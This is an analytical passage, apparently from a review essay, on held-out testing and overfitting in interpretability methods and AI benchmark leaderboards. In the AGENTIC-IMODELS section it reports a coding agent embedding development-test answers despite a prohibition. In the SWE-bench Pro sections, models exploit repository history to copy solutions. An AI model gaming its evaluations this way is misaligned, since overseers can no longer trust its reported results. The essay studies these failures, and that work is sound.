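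Huang and colleagues attribute the low scores of early-layer features to the features' "fail[ure] to generalize to unseen entities". The scores could also be low because the features failed on the training entities too. Each test score in the table is the highest across 32 layers, so the test split was also used to choose the layer, which is normally done on a validation split.

The researchers handled the feature dictionary more carefully. They trained it on 100,000 Wikipedia sentences for each kind of entity, all mentioning an entity from the training split, and then fitted a classifier to pick out the relevant features. When someone else has trained the dictionary on general text, as in *MIB*, that text may mention the test entities, even if the researcher selects features using only the training split.

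### Known answers

Some benchmarks instead use models whose internal workings or decision rules researchers already know. InterpBench contains small models trained to implement particular circuits, so a researcher can compare the connections a method finds with the true ones. A circuit that overfits to chance features of its examples will lose points for including the wrong connections.

*MIB* includes one six-layer model of this kind. A method's score on this model is the chance that it ranks a random connection in the true circuit above a random one outside it, so guessing should give about 0.5. The best method scored 0.81. Edge activation patching, which measures the effect of each connection exactly instead of estimating it, scored only 0.28, although its circuits for GPT-2 Small were among the most faithful on the same task. *MIB* used fewer examples for this slow method, which may be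 part of the reason. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat high held-out faithfulness as proof that a method has found the right connections. But it comes from one small model, and the circuits in InterpBench are simpler than those in ordinary language models.

Pando (2026) applies the idea to decision rules. It contains more than 720 language models fine-tuned to make yes-or-no decisions by following known decision trees. Some also learned to explain their decisions honestly, others learned to give false explanations, and the rest give none. A language model acting as investigator receives a fixed set of inputs and decisions, with or without the output of an interpretability tool, and predicts decisions on held-out inputs. The version without a tool serves as a baseline, because an investigator can often guess a rule from examples alone. Where the models gave false explanations or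 none, gradient-based tools improved predictions over this baseline, but the other tools did not reliably do so.

| Benchmark | What researchers fit | What is new or known in the test | Main published scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RAVEL* | A feature for one attribute | New entities or new templates | Test, best layer |
| *MIB*, circuits | A circuit | New examples, with new names and objects for indirect objects | Public and private test |
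| *MIB*, stored values | A featurizer and a set of features | New examples | Average and best layer, split not named |
| InterpBench model in *MIB* | A circuit | True connections known | Agreement with the true connections |
| Pando | An investigator's account of a rule | New inputs, with the true rule known | Predictions on held-out inputs |

Two other benchmarks are narrower. SAEBench compares only sparse autoencoders. AxBench tests how well methods can steer a model's behaviour, and *MIB* notes that sparse autoencoders did poorly on it compared with simple baselines.

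### Models with planted behaviours

Researchers also test interpretability methods on models they have trained to show an odd behaviour. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, planted three such behaviours: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military discussions. They planted each in several ways, producing 61 models, and trained 96 more to imitate models with these behaviours.

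In this design, the researchers excluded the held-out prompts from the model's own further training and used them to check that the behaviour was present and equally strong in each version, since a stronger behaviour might be easier to detect. They adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training data until the versions matched on a validation set of prompts that should trigger the behaviour, then reported its strength on a separate test set. Nearly all the directly trained versions were within 6 points of a reference version on the test set. On a third set of prompts, which should not trigger the behaviour, those versions showed it only 0.14% of the time on average.

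The interpretability methods used other prompts. In one test, the team amplified the difference between the altered model's activations and the original's while the altered model answered prompts unrelated to the behaviour. A language model acting as investigator, which didn't know the behaviour, read the answers and proposed what it might be, and another language model judged the proposal. With related prompts, the investigator could have identified the behaviour from the altered model's answers without any amplification.

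The behaviours were about equally strong, but the methods' success varied widely with how the team had planted them. The methods often did worse when the planted data had been part of the model's original post-training, which is more realistic than adding it afterwards. They generally did much worse on the models trained by imitation. A method that succeeds on one planted model with entirely new prompts may therefore fail on another model with the same behaviour. For a claim about new models, the independent units are models and behaviours, and even this large collection has only three behaviours in two families of language model.

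## Interpretability experiments in which fitted and held-out scores part

Interpretability benchmarks mostly publish only test scores, but some individual experiments also score an explanation on the examples used to fit or choose it, or on examples that are new in some further way, such as sentences with unfamiliar names. The clearest case involves distributed alignment search (DAS), the best overall method in *MIB* for finding stored values.

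### How distributed alignment search works

The simplest swap copies one neuron's value from one run into another, but it fails if each neuron carries a mixture of quantities. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a toy network that has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output "true" only if both are 1. Its first layer rotates the inputs by 20 degrees, so its two neurons hold

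H₁ = x₁ cos 20° − x₂ sin 20°

H₂ = x₁ sin 20° + x₂ cos 20°

and it outputs "true" when H₁ + H₂ is more than 1.8. On the input (0, 1) the neurons are −0.34 and 0.94, so the output is "false". If H₁ stored the first input, copying its value from a run on (1, 1) should change the output to "true". But that value is 0.60, the sum rises only to 1.54, and the output stays "false". If the researcher first rotates the pair of neurons back by 20 degrees, each coordinate holds one input. Copying the first coordinate and undoing the rotation gives a sum of 1.88, and the output becomes "true".

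In a real network nobody knows the right rotation, so DAS learns it. The researcher proposes an algorithm and decides how many coordinates should hold each of its variables. A program then adjusts the rotation so that the network's outputs on a training set of swaps match the algorithm's predictions as closely as possible. Researchers normally use held-out swaps to compute interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps for which the output matches the prediction.

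Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, applied the method to sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". Their proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. If the first person gives, the answer is the second name, and vice versa. One swap works like this:

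1. The model reads the sentence about Juana and Kristi. The second person gives, so the answer is "Juana".
2. The model reads another sentence, say "Friends Omar and Lena found a coin in the park. Omar gave it to". Here the first person gives.
3. The researcher rotates the activations from both runs at the chosen layer and overwrites the chosen coordinates of the first with those of the second.
4. She undoes the rotation and lets the model finish the first sentence.

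The algorithm now combines the names from the first sentence with the order from the second, so it predicts "Kristi". The swap succeeds if the model ranks "Kristi" above "Juana". Guessing between the two names would succeed about half the time.

### A perfect score on a random model

A rotation is a linear map, but the underlying theory doesn't require linearity. Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation with a small neural network that can be run backwards, since step 4 needs an inverse. They trained these non-linear maps with two passes over a million swaps and tested them on Pythia, a family of language models whose developers released copies from many stages of training.

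The non-linear map reached 100% IIA on randomly initialized models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters, even though such models can't do the task at all. The largest model could do the task only after about 3,000 training steps, yet an eight-layer map gave near-perfect IIA at every stage of training. The linear map's IIA followed the model's own performance much more closely.

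These scores were held-out in that no sentence appeared in both the training and test splits, but names could appear in both. In an appendix, Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on the largest model with separate sets of names.

| Model parameters | Map | IIA when names can recur | IIA on new names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Non-linear | Perfect | No alignment found |
| Fully trained | Non-linear | Near-perfect | Perfect |
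| Fully trained | Linear | Near-perfect | Reasonably high |

Unlike the original split, the split by name could distinguish a model that does the task from one that doesn't. The original test sentences were new, but their names had appeared in training, much as the restaurant classifier's test sentences were new but used templates from training. *MIB*'s private test avoids this problem by using unseen names.

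A likely explanation is that a random model still preserves its input. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random parameters almost certainly gives different inputs different activations, so a flexible map can use the activations to identify the names and which person is giving. For each name in the training split, the map can also learn an activation that makes the remaining layers output that name. It can't do this for a name outside the training split, and a random model, unlike a trained one, has no general way of copying a name from the sentence into the answer.

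The paper's main text says only that the map fails when the names are disjoint, not that the trained model kept its alignment. A reader who skips the appendix could easily conclude that non-linear maps never transfer to new names.

The test on new names would be more convincing with a training score beside it, because the failure could in principle come from a poorly trained map. Non-linear maps were hard to train, and some had low IIA for thousands of steps before it suddenly jumped. When Sutter and colleagues tried five other copies of the largest model, each trained from a different random start, even the non-linear map did not align with one copy that had learned the task, and they suspect that the map was poorly trained. Poor training seems an unlikely cause of the failure on new names, because the non-linear map fitted the random model when names could recur, but a high IIA on the training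 names would rule it out.

### What the theorem shows

Sutter and colleagues also prove that, under five assumptions, some map gives a perfect match between any network and any algorithm for the same task. The assumptions are:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite strings of text are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible answer.
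- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The proof relies on the fact that actual inputs and swaps can produce only countably many activations, while uncountably many activations would lead to any given answer. So a map can always send the result of each swap to an unused activation that gives the right answer. Such a map is in effect a lookup table for every possible swap, and Sutter and colleagues call it "a form of extreme overfitting".

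The theorem therefore shows that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples or that a learned map would work on new ones. It also doesn't cover the random models, which fail the last assumption, so the evidence about them comes entirely from experiments. In practice, the maps could not match every algorithm. On a task that compares lists of numbers, IIA stayed near 50% for an algorithm that only stores the first list, probably because the map was too small.

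Sutter and colleagues conclude that generalisation should play a crucial role in this kind of analysis. However, they also point out that their maps did generalise to unseen test data in most experiments, and new names are not a complete remedy. In one experiment, they trained small networks to use a known algorithm. The task was to judge whether

(a and b) or (b and c)

is true, where each letter stands for whether two lists of numbers are equal. A network can follow that formula or compute the equivalent "b and (a or c)". With a linear map, IIA was near perfect for the algorithm they had trained in and about 75% for the other. When they trained in the other algorithm instead, the wrong one scored about 65%. With a non-linear map, both algorithms scored close to 100% in both cases.

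These test swaps used newly generated random numbers, so there were no names to memorise. The map was flexible enough to do part of the computation itself, and it did so correctly on new inputs. A held-out score can expose a map that has memorised its training examples, but not one that has learned the task. To detect a map that has learned the task, a researcher needs to limit the map or test it on something it should fail. Sutter and colleagues suggest using linear maps when there is reason to think the model stores the quantity linearly, and otherwise weighing accuracy against complexity. They admit they have no principled way to strike that balance.

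### Control tasks for probes

Researchers had the same argument earlier about probes. A probe that labels the words in a sentence as nouns, verbs and so on might be using a distinction already encoded in the model, or it might have learned from its own training examples that "dog" is a noun. Testing the probe on held-out sentences does little to distinguish these possibilities, because most words in those sentences also occur in the training sentences.

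Control tasks like those in *CausalGym* go back to John Hewitt and Percy Liang, who proposed them for probes in 2019. The researcher gives each word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "dog" might always be a 7 and "run" always a 3, and trains the same kind of probe to predict these labels. Because the labels are random, the probe can succeed only by identifying each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

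Two hypothetical probes both label 97% of held-out words correctly, but one scores 70% on the control task and the other 93%, so their selectivities are 27 and 4 points. The second probe could have reached most of its score by memorising words, while the first probably relied more on the model. Hewitt and Liang found a similar pattern when they compared linear probes with small neural networks. The networks' extra flexibility barely improved accuracy on the real task but greatly improved it on the control.

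A control task and a split by word both address a probe's ability to memorise. The control task measures that ability, and the split removes its benefit by testing the probe on unseen words. The random model in Sutter and colleagues' experiments is another kind of control, since a method that finds an algorithm in it would probably find that algorithm in any model.

### A carry swap that never worked

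A low held-out score alone does not show that a method overfitted. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) looked for the carried digit in Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter language model, as it worked through additions in writing. He compared an early version, after supervised fine-tuning on example answers, with the final version, which had two further stages of training.

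Dalton used a form of DAS that also learns how many coordinates to swap. One problem might be 1232 + 2316 = 3548, where the units, 2 + 6, add to 8 and carry nothing into the tens column. In another, the units might be 9 + 9, which also leaves an 8 but carries a 1. If the swap transfers only the carry from the second problem to the first, the model should answer the first with 3558. Dalton chose pairs in which exactly one digit should change, and counted a swap as successful only if the whole answer matched the prediction.

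He trained the swaps on 1,024 pairs of problems, used a validation split of 256 pairs to choose among layers, positions in the text and random starting points, and kept 64 pairs for the final test.

| Result | Early version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Whole answer as predicted, tuning pairs | 3.1% | 9.4% |
| Whole answer as predicted, held-out pairs | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| Target digit changed, held-out pairs | 1.6% | 14.1% |
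| Other digits preserved, held-out pairs | 62.5% | 90.3% |

The early version succeeded on one of the 64 held-out pairs and the final version on eight. If Dalton had published only these scores, a reader might have thought that the method had found a carry variable that failed to transfer to new problems. The tuning scores make this less plausible, because even the best of several candidates almost never worked on the pairs used to choose it. The small differences between tuning and held-out scores could easily be chance, since 12.5% on 64 pairs has a standard error of about 4 points.

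The simplest explanation is that the method failed to fit, although the tuning scores don't quite establish this. The tuning pairs helped to choose the swap but not to train it, so a method that had memorised the 1,024 training pairs would also do badly on the tuning pairs. A training score would distinguish a failure to fit from memorisation, but Dalton doesn't give one. If the training score were also near zero, the next step would be to try a different layer, optimisation or idea of what a carry is. If it were near 100%, more training pairs might help.

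Dalton's probes had more success at reading the carry. At the end of the prompt, they identified the incoming carry on held-out problems 71% of the time in the early version and 74% in the final one, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value. But pushing the activations along the direction the probe found changed the answer no more than pushing them in random directions. A probe that generalises well shows that the information is present on new examples, but showing that the model uses it requires a separate test.

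### Interpretability tools written by an agent

People usually design the explanations and tests in this field, but in *AGENTIC-IMODELS* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026), an AI coding agent designed new types of model for predicting a number from a table of data. Each fitted model had to print a description of itself. A language model that saw only this description then answered questions about how the fitted model would behave, and the interpretability score was the share it answered correctly.

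One of the tests shows how this works with a standard method. The program fits the method to artificial data, and the printed description gives a formula:

y = 2.98·x₀ + 1.97·x₁ + 0.03·x₂ + 0.01

One question is what the model predicts when x₀ is 2 and the other inputs are 0, and the correct answer is 5.97. Others are about which input matters most, or what input value would produce a given output.

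Singh and colleagues wrote 200 such tests and randomly chose 43 for development. After each change to its code, the agent ran these 43 tests and a check of predictive accuracy, and used the results to decide what to try next. It never used the other 157. Across nine runs, it produced 467 working models.

Some of the models scored well on the 43 development tests and much lower on the 157 held-out ones. When the researchers read the descriptions, they found that these models often included the answers to the development questions, even though the agent's instructions prohibited this. In the example above, a description could pass the test by including the number 5.97, whatever formula the model used. A development score for such a model measures only access to the questions, and a score pooled over all 200 tests would hide part of the problem.

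The main comparisons in *AGENTIC-IMODELS* use the held-out tests, so recitation doesn't inflate the scores, and many of the tools still do well. One evolved model passed 69% of the held-out tests, while an established interpretable method with roughly the same predictive performance passed 49%. A 20-point difference on 157 tests is unlikely to be due to chance. Singh and colleagues also re-scored 103 models from one run on 16 new datasets and found that the best evolved models still combined accuracy and interpretability better than the older methods.

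After removing the models whose held-out scores were much lower than their development scores, they report a correlation of 0.65 between the two scores in four runs. This somewhat overstates the agreement, because removing the worst disagreements raises the correlation whatever caused them.

They suggest hiding the questions behind an interface that returns only scores. That would stop the agent from copying answers but would not prevent adaptive overfitting. The 157 tests come from the same six categories as the 43, so they measure performance only on new questions of familiar kinds.

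### Explanation scores that change with the sample

Comparing scores on two splits is informative only if each score is reasonably stable, and scores for individual explanations often aren't. To explain a feature in a sparse autoencoder, researchers commonly have one language model read passages in which the feature is active and describe what they have in common. Another model then uses the description to predict where the feature will be active in other passages, so the explanation's score comes from held-out passages.

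van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested how much such scores depend on choices that should not matter. They scored about 250 features in each of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They repeated the process with different random samples of active passages, and with reworded versions of the same explanations. They also varied the collection of text and the model that wrote the explanations.

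The experiments used four scores. Simulation compares predicted and actual activity at each token. Detection measures whether the second language model can distinguish active passages from inactive ones, and fuzzing does the same for marked tokens within a passage. Purity measures whether the feature's strongest activations occur only with the described concept.

To measure reliability, they used the intraclass correlation, which is the variance between features divided by the total variance:

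ICC = between-feature variance/(between-feature variance + within-feature variance)

A value near 1 means each feature keeps roughly the same score when the researchers repeat the process. A value near 0 means a feature's score one time barely helps predict its score the next. Estimates can fall slightly below 0.

| Score | New sample, Pythia | New sample, Apertus | New wording, Pythia | New wording, Apertus |
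|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Detection | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Fuzzing | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Purity | −0.01 | −0.08 | 0.65 | 0.85 |

Changing only the wording had little effect on any score except fuzzing, but changing the sample of passages made all four scores unreliable. For three of the four, the ten best features on one sample overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as two random lists would, or less. A researcher who selects the highest-scoring features for closer study is therefore mostly selecting features that scored high by chance, and should score them again on a fresh sample before relying on them.

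van der Ben and colleagues also warn against using these scores to compare designs of sparse autoencoder. For the simulation score on Pythia, the random sample accounted for 59% of the variance and the design for less than 7%. That comparison is less damaging than it looks, because researchers usually compare designs by their average over many features. If the errors for 250 features are independent, averaging shrinks them by a factor of about 16. But averaging won't remove a difference caused by the choice of text, which can affect all the features at once. The differences between designs were also inconsistent, with one pair differing noticeably on simulation and hardly at all on fuzzing.

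With this much noise, it would be hard to interpret a gap between a single feature's score on the passages used to write the explanation and its score on new ones. Repeating the sampling several times would show how large a gap could arise by chance.

### Claims about a narrow distribution

Some explanations hold up on new examples of a familiar kind but fail on other kinds. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), Dan Friedman and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences of balanced brackets, among other data, and then simplified the models' internal activations, for instance by keeping only a few dimensions or by grouping similar activations together. The simplified models closely matched the originals on sequences like those in training, but matched them less well on sequences with unfamiliar structures or deeper nesting. In some cases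 the original model handled the new sequences correctly and its simplified version did not, so someone who had studied the simplified version would have underestimated the original.

One could reply that this is no failure at all. A circuit may properly be a claim about one narrow distribution, such as sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. A model may use different components for other text, and a researcher who has described one mechanism hasn't promised to describe the rest. van der Ben and colleagues make a similar allowance for features. If a feature scores well on general web text and badly on computer code, it may be specific to web text, so its score may be right both times. (They add that this can't explain why scores also disagreed between two collections of general web text.)

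I think the reply is sound about distribution shift, but it doesn't remove the need for a held-out split. Even a narrow distribution usually contains far more examples than anyone uses to find the circuit, so the researcher still has to test the circuit on new examples from that distribution. She also has to decide what belongs to the distribution. If the claim covers any two names, the test needs new names, but if it covers only the 50 names on a list, the test can reuse them and the report should give the list.

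The result on the random model wouldn't support a narrower claim either, because the model could not do the task, even though the non-linear map perfectly predicted the effect of new swaps on familiar names. A report on a narrow circuit therefore needs to show that the model performs the task without intervention, and how the same method scores on a random model or a control task. It should also describe the templates, the altered inputs used for the swaps, and any examples the researcher discarded because the model got them wrong. If all the evidence comes from sentences about giving, the title and abstract should claim a circuit for those sentences, not for how the model keeps track of people.

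## What leaderboards with public and private sets show

Some leaderboard operators score the same finished system on a public test set and a private one. The difference between the scores can show how much developers raised the public score by learning from the public items, but only if the two sets are equally hard and nothing else about the test changes. Both conditions usually hold on Kaggle, which has the largest body of evidence, but often don't on the newer benchmarks for language models.

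### Kaggle's random split

Entrants to a Kaggle competition receive a labeled training split and an unlabeled test set, and submit predictions for the whole test set. Kaggle divides the test set into a public and a private part without telling entrants which examples are in each. It publishes only the public scores during the competition and uses the private scores to decide the winner.

Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Most organisers split their test sets at random, so distribution shift can't explain a consistent gap between the scores. Entrants never saw the test labels and could learn about them only through the scores. The comparison therefore measures adaptive overfitting almost in isolation.

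The researchers found very little overfitting to the public scores. In 33 of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, public and private scores agreed closely across all submissions. The differences were slightly larger among the top 10% of submissions, which entrants had probably tuned most heavily to the public scores. In a contest to predict insurance purchases, which had 24,532 submissions, the public score was about a point higher than the private one. In a speech recognition contest, it was about a point lower.

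A stricter test found some irregularities. Roelofs and colleagues took each submission's total number of errors and calculated how often a random division of the test set would produce a gap at least as large as the real one. In the largest competitions, big gaps were generally more common than expected by chance. They were most common among the top submissions and least common among each team's first submission, as would be expected from adaptive overfitting. But the insurance contest had almost 200,000 test examples, so even a half-point gap was about two standard errors. Some adaptive overfitting probably occurred, but it was too small to matter for most purposes.

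In five of the accuracy competitions, the average gap was larger than 2 points. Roelofs and colleagues traced these cases to the test sets. The organisers of a contest on robot sensors had not split their data at random. Another contest used about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. The other three had at most 210 private examples, and one had only 90 public ones. With 90 public and 210 private examples and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error of the gap is 5 points. Averaging over a thousand submissions doesn't remove this error, because they are all scored on the same split. The researchers tentatively suggest a minimum of 10,000 test examples.

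Rankings can change a lot between the public and private sets even when the scores agree. If hundreds of entrants are within a fraction of a point of one another, small random differences between the sets will reorder them. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a study of 15 years of competitions, reports that public and private scores generally move together but with considerable variance.

Roelofs and colleagues question whether limiting the reuse of test sets makes results more reliable. Their doubts may not apply to other leaderboards. A Kaggle entrant who tunes a system to the public examples risks losing the prize, but a developer who advertises a public score does not have that reason to hold back. The developer of a language model may also have trained it on the test answers, which Kaggle's entrants could not do.

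### o3 on public and semi-private puzzles

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 model in December 2024 on 400 public puzzles and 100 semi-private ones. It doesn't publish the semi-private puzzles, but it has to send them to developers' servers to test their models, so they could leak. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives these results:

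| Attempts sampled per puzzle | Semi-private | Public | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | 82.8% | 7.1 points |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | 91.5% | 4.0 points |

The standard errors of the two differences are 4.7 and 3.6 points, so both differences could be due to chance. The amount of computation mattered more. The run in the second row used about 172 times as much as the run in the first and scored 11.8 points higher on the semi-private set. A reader who compared the 91.5% with the 75.7% would see a gap of almost 16 points and might attribute it to the split, though it came mostly from the extra computation.

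ARC Prize also disclosed that OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles, a separate set, and that the foundation had not yet tested a version without that training. The table can't show how much the training helped, because the public and semi-private puzzles are of the same general kind and practice on similar puzzles should raise both scores. To measure the effect, ARC Prize would have needed to give the same 100 semi-private puzzles to a version of o3 without that training.

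By 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation had come to see the similarity between public and private puzzles as a weakness of the benchmark. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a developer could exploit it. A model writes new puzzles in the style of the public ones, solves them, checks the solutions with a program and trains on its successful reasoning. After millions of puzzles, it has practised on something close to almost every private puzzle without having seen any of them. Its public and private scores could then be almost equal, but both too high.

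The foundation believes that something like this happened to its first two benchmarks, whether or not developers intended it. Its main published evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt gave the grids as numbers and did not mention ARC-AGI, yet the model's reasoning used the colours that the benchmark assigns to those numbers. The model had evidently learned the benchmark's conventions, but this doesn't show how much that knowledge affected its score.

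### A private set that is different on purpose

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal. It has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private ones for a competition. The designers made the private games harder than the public ones and based them on largely different mechanics, so that training on imitations of the public games would help less.

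Scores depend on efficiency as well as success, and later levels count for more. If the human baseline for a level is 10 actions and a system takes 100, the system earns (10/100)², or 1%, for that level.

ARC Prize doesn't include scores on the public games in its official leaderboard. It can't stop developers from using those games in development, and it has released a program that scores 100% on all 25 by replaying human moves. The public games are also easier than the private ones, so a gap between public and private scores would not by itself indicate overfitting.

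At the release in March 2026, the best semi-private score was 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6. The foundation's September 2026 post *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two verified semi-private scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. Each score comes from a different harness, the software that passes the model the state of the game, manages its record of earlier moves and carries out its actions. The first comes from the foundation's standard harness, which it uses to compare models from different companies, and the second from a harness with features that OpenAI designed for managing long histories. The 37-point difference is thus an effect of the harness, and neither score measures how the model would do on public games.

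People can also fit a harness to the public games. In an early test, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games, then tried the harnesses on the full public set, which included 22 games the researchers had not seen. On one of these unfamiliar games, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one built at Duke University. On another, it scored 0.0% both ways. The harness therefore carried over to one unfamiliar game, although *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that success on familiar games does not carry over to unfamiliar ones. Separate results for the three familiar games and the 22 others would show how often the harness helped on unfamiliar games.

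### FrontierMath and the o3-mini scores

FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems written by the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI, whose models have been tested on the benchmark, commissioned and owns 300 problems and can see the statements and solutions of all but 50. For those 50, the holdout, OpenAI receives only the statements. Epoch AI can test any company's models on the problems.

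Access to solutions does not prove that anyone trained on them. Withholding the holdout solutions prevents only the most direct kind of exposure, because a company that has the problem statements could still commission its own solutions or collect training problems on the same topics.

In 2025, OpenAI reported a score of 32% for its o3-mini model, while Epoch's own run gave 11%. OpenAI's access may explain some of the difference, but the two organisations could also have used different subsets of problems, different scaffolds (also called harnesses, which may let a model run code, for example) and different amounts of computation. The two scores alone aren't enough to work out how much each factor contributed.

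Suppose OpenAI's 32% came from the 250 problems whose solutions it had, Epoch ran all 300, and everything else was the same. Epoch's score would then have been at least 26.7%, even if the model had failed every holdout problem. Access to the solutions could explain Epoch's 11% by itself only if OpenAI had no solutions to most of the problems in Epoch's run. Otherwise, the scaffold, the amount of computation or some other difference in the problems must explain much of the gap.

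Running each organisation's set-up on both groups of problems would give a better comparison, with four scores instead of two. If OpenAI's set-up scored about 32% on both groups and Epoch's scored about 11% on both, the difference in set-ups would explain the disagreement. If both set-ups did much better on the 250 than on the holdout, access would be a more likely explanation, although the holdout might also be harder.

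Even this comparison would miss small effects, because the holdout is small. At a score of 32%, the difference between scores on 250 problems and on 50 has a standard error of about 7 points, so a 10-point advantage could easily be mistaken for chance. Nor would an equal or slightly better score on the holdout show that access made no difference.

### The three sets of SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro tests whether an AI agent can fix bugs and add features in real software. The agent receives a project's code and a description of the task, and its changes must pass tests that it does not see. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, describe three sets:

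| Set | Tasks | Source | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects | Published |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source projects | Not published |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 private projects from startups | Published |

The open-source projects have licences such as the GPL. Scale AI, the company behind the benchmark, expects these licences to discourage developers from training on the code, but they don't make it harder to find. The startups' code was never public, so training on it is much less likely.

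The published results look very different depending on how many turns the agent had to work on each task:

| Model | Public, 250 turns | Public, 50 turns | Commercial, 50 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 41.8% | 25.9% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | not given | 22.7% | 17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42.7% | 17.6% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | not given | 13.5% | 10.1% |

Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* project page lists the limit of 250 turns. Deng and colleagues comment on the large gap between public and commercial scores right after presenting the higher public figures. Morph, a company that sells coding tools, prints Claude Sonnet 4's scores of 42.7% and 9.1% side by side. Of the 33.6-point difference, 25.1 points come from the tighter limits and 8.5 from the change of tasks.

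With 50 turns allowed on both sets, the gaps between public and private scores range from 3.4 to 10.2 points. If we treat the tasks as independent, GPT-5's gap is nearly four standard errors and Claude Opus 4.1's is a little under two. But tasks from the same project resemble one another, and some models solve more than half the tasks from one public project and under a tenth from another. Because the tasks come from only 11 public and 18 private projects, the comparison is much less precise than it would be with 731 and 276 independent tasks.

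Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard page presents the drop as evidence that private code gives a more realistic measure of generalisation. The drop could equally mean that startups' code is harder to work with. Some newer results, which Morph copied from Scale's leaderboards in September 2026, are more suggestive. Three models that Scale ran with the same harness on both sets lost very different amounts:

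| Model | Public | Commercial | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 points |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 points |

If the commercial tasks were harder for all models, we would expect more similar drops. GPT-5.4 may have had more exposure to the public projects, or it may be weaker at the kind of code startups write. The difference could also be due to chance, since the commercial scores have 95% intervals of about ±6 points.

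Results on this benchmark also come from different harnesses. According to Morph, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Codex scored 56.4% on the public set with OpenAI's own harness and 41.0% with Scale's. That difference is larger than most of the differences between scores on the public and commercial sets.

One weakness of the benchmark was unrelated to training data. Morph describes a March 2026 bug report about test environments that contained each project's full history, including the commit with the solution. The person who filed it found that Claude Opus 4.6 had exploited this in 21% of 100 tasks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, dropped the benchmark after finding models that copied solutions in this way. Keeping tasks private doesn't prevent this, since an agent could do the same in a private project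 whose history was left in place.

### OpenAI's audit of the public tasks

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July, when its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks were broken.

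An automated filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated them by running the tests and reading the code, and a researcher who reviewed the agents' reports judged 200 tasks broken. Five software engineers separately examined each flagged task, and their review found 249 broken. In some tasks, the tests required details that the description never mentioned, so correct solutions failed. In others, the description left out a requirement or pointed to the wrong behaviour. Some tests were so lax that an incomplete fix would pass.

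The true number could be higher, because neither review covered the tasks that the filter had passed. OpenAI also has a stake in the benchmark, which ranks its models against its competitors' models. But *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an outsider's audit that found 15% to 24% of the cases unsolvable, for similar reasons.

OpenAI reports that the best pass rate on the public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which is above the ceiling of about 70% that one might expect broken tasks to impose. A system at 80.3% fails 144 tasks. The engineers judged 249 broken, about 69 of them mainly because the tests were too lax. That leaves 180 with some other main defect, so the system must have passed at least 36 of those. It might have guessed what the project's maintainers had done, but it might also have seen the original code in training or found it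 in the project's history. High scores on tasks like these may therefore be a sign of exposure to the original code.

The audit also complicates the comparison with the commercial set. A model that solves 70% of sound tasks and no broken ones would score 49% on a set with 30% broken tasks and 38.5% on a set with 45%. That 10.5-point drop would look just like the ones in the tables above, even though exposure played no part in it. Only Scale and its partners can check whether the commercial set has more broken tasks than the public one.

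### Who can check a private set

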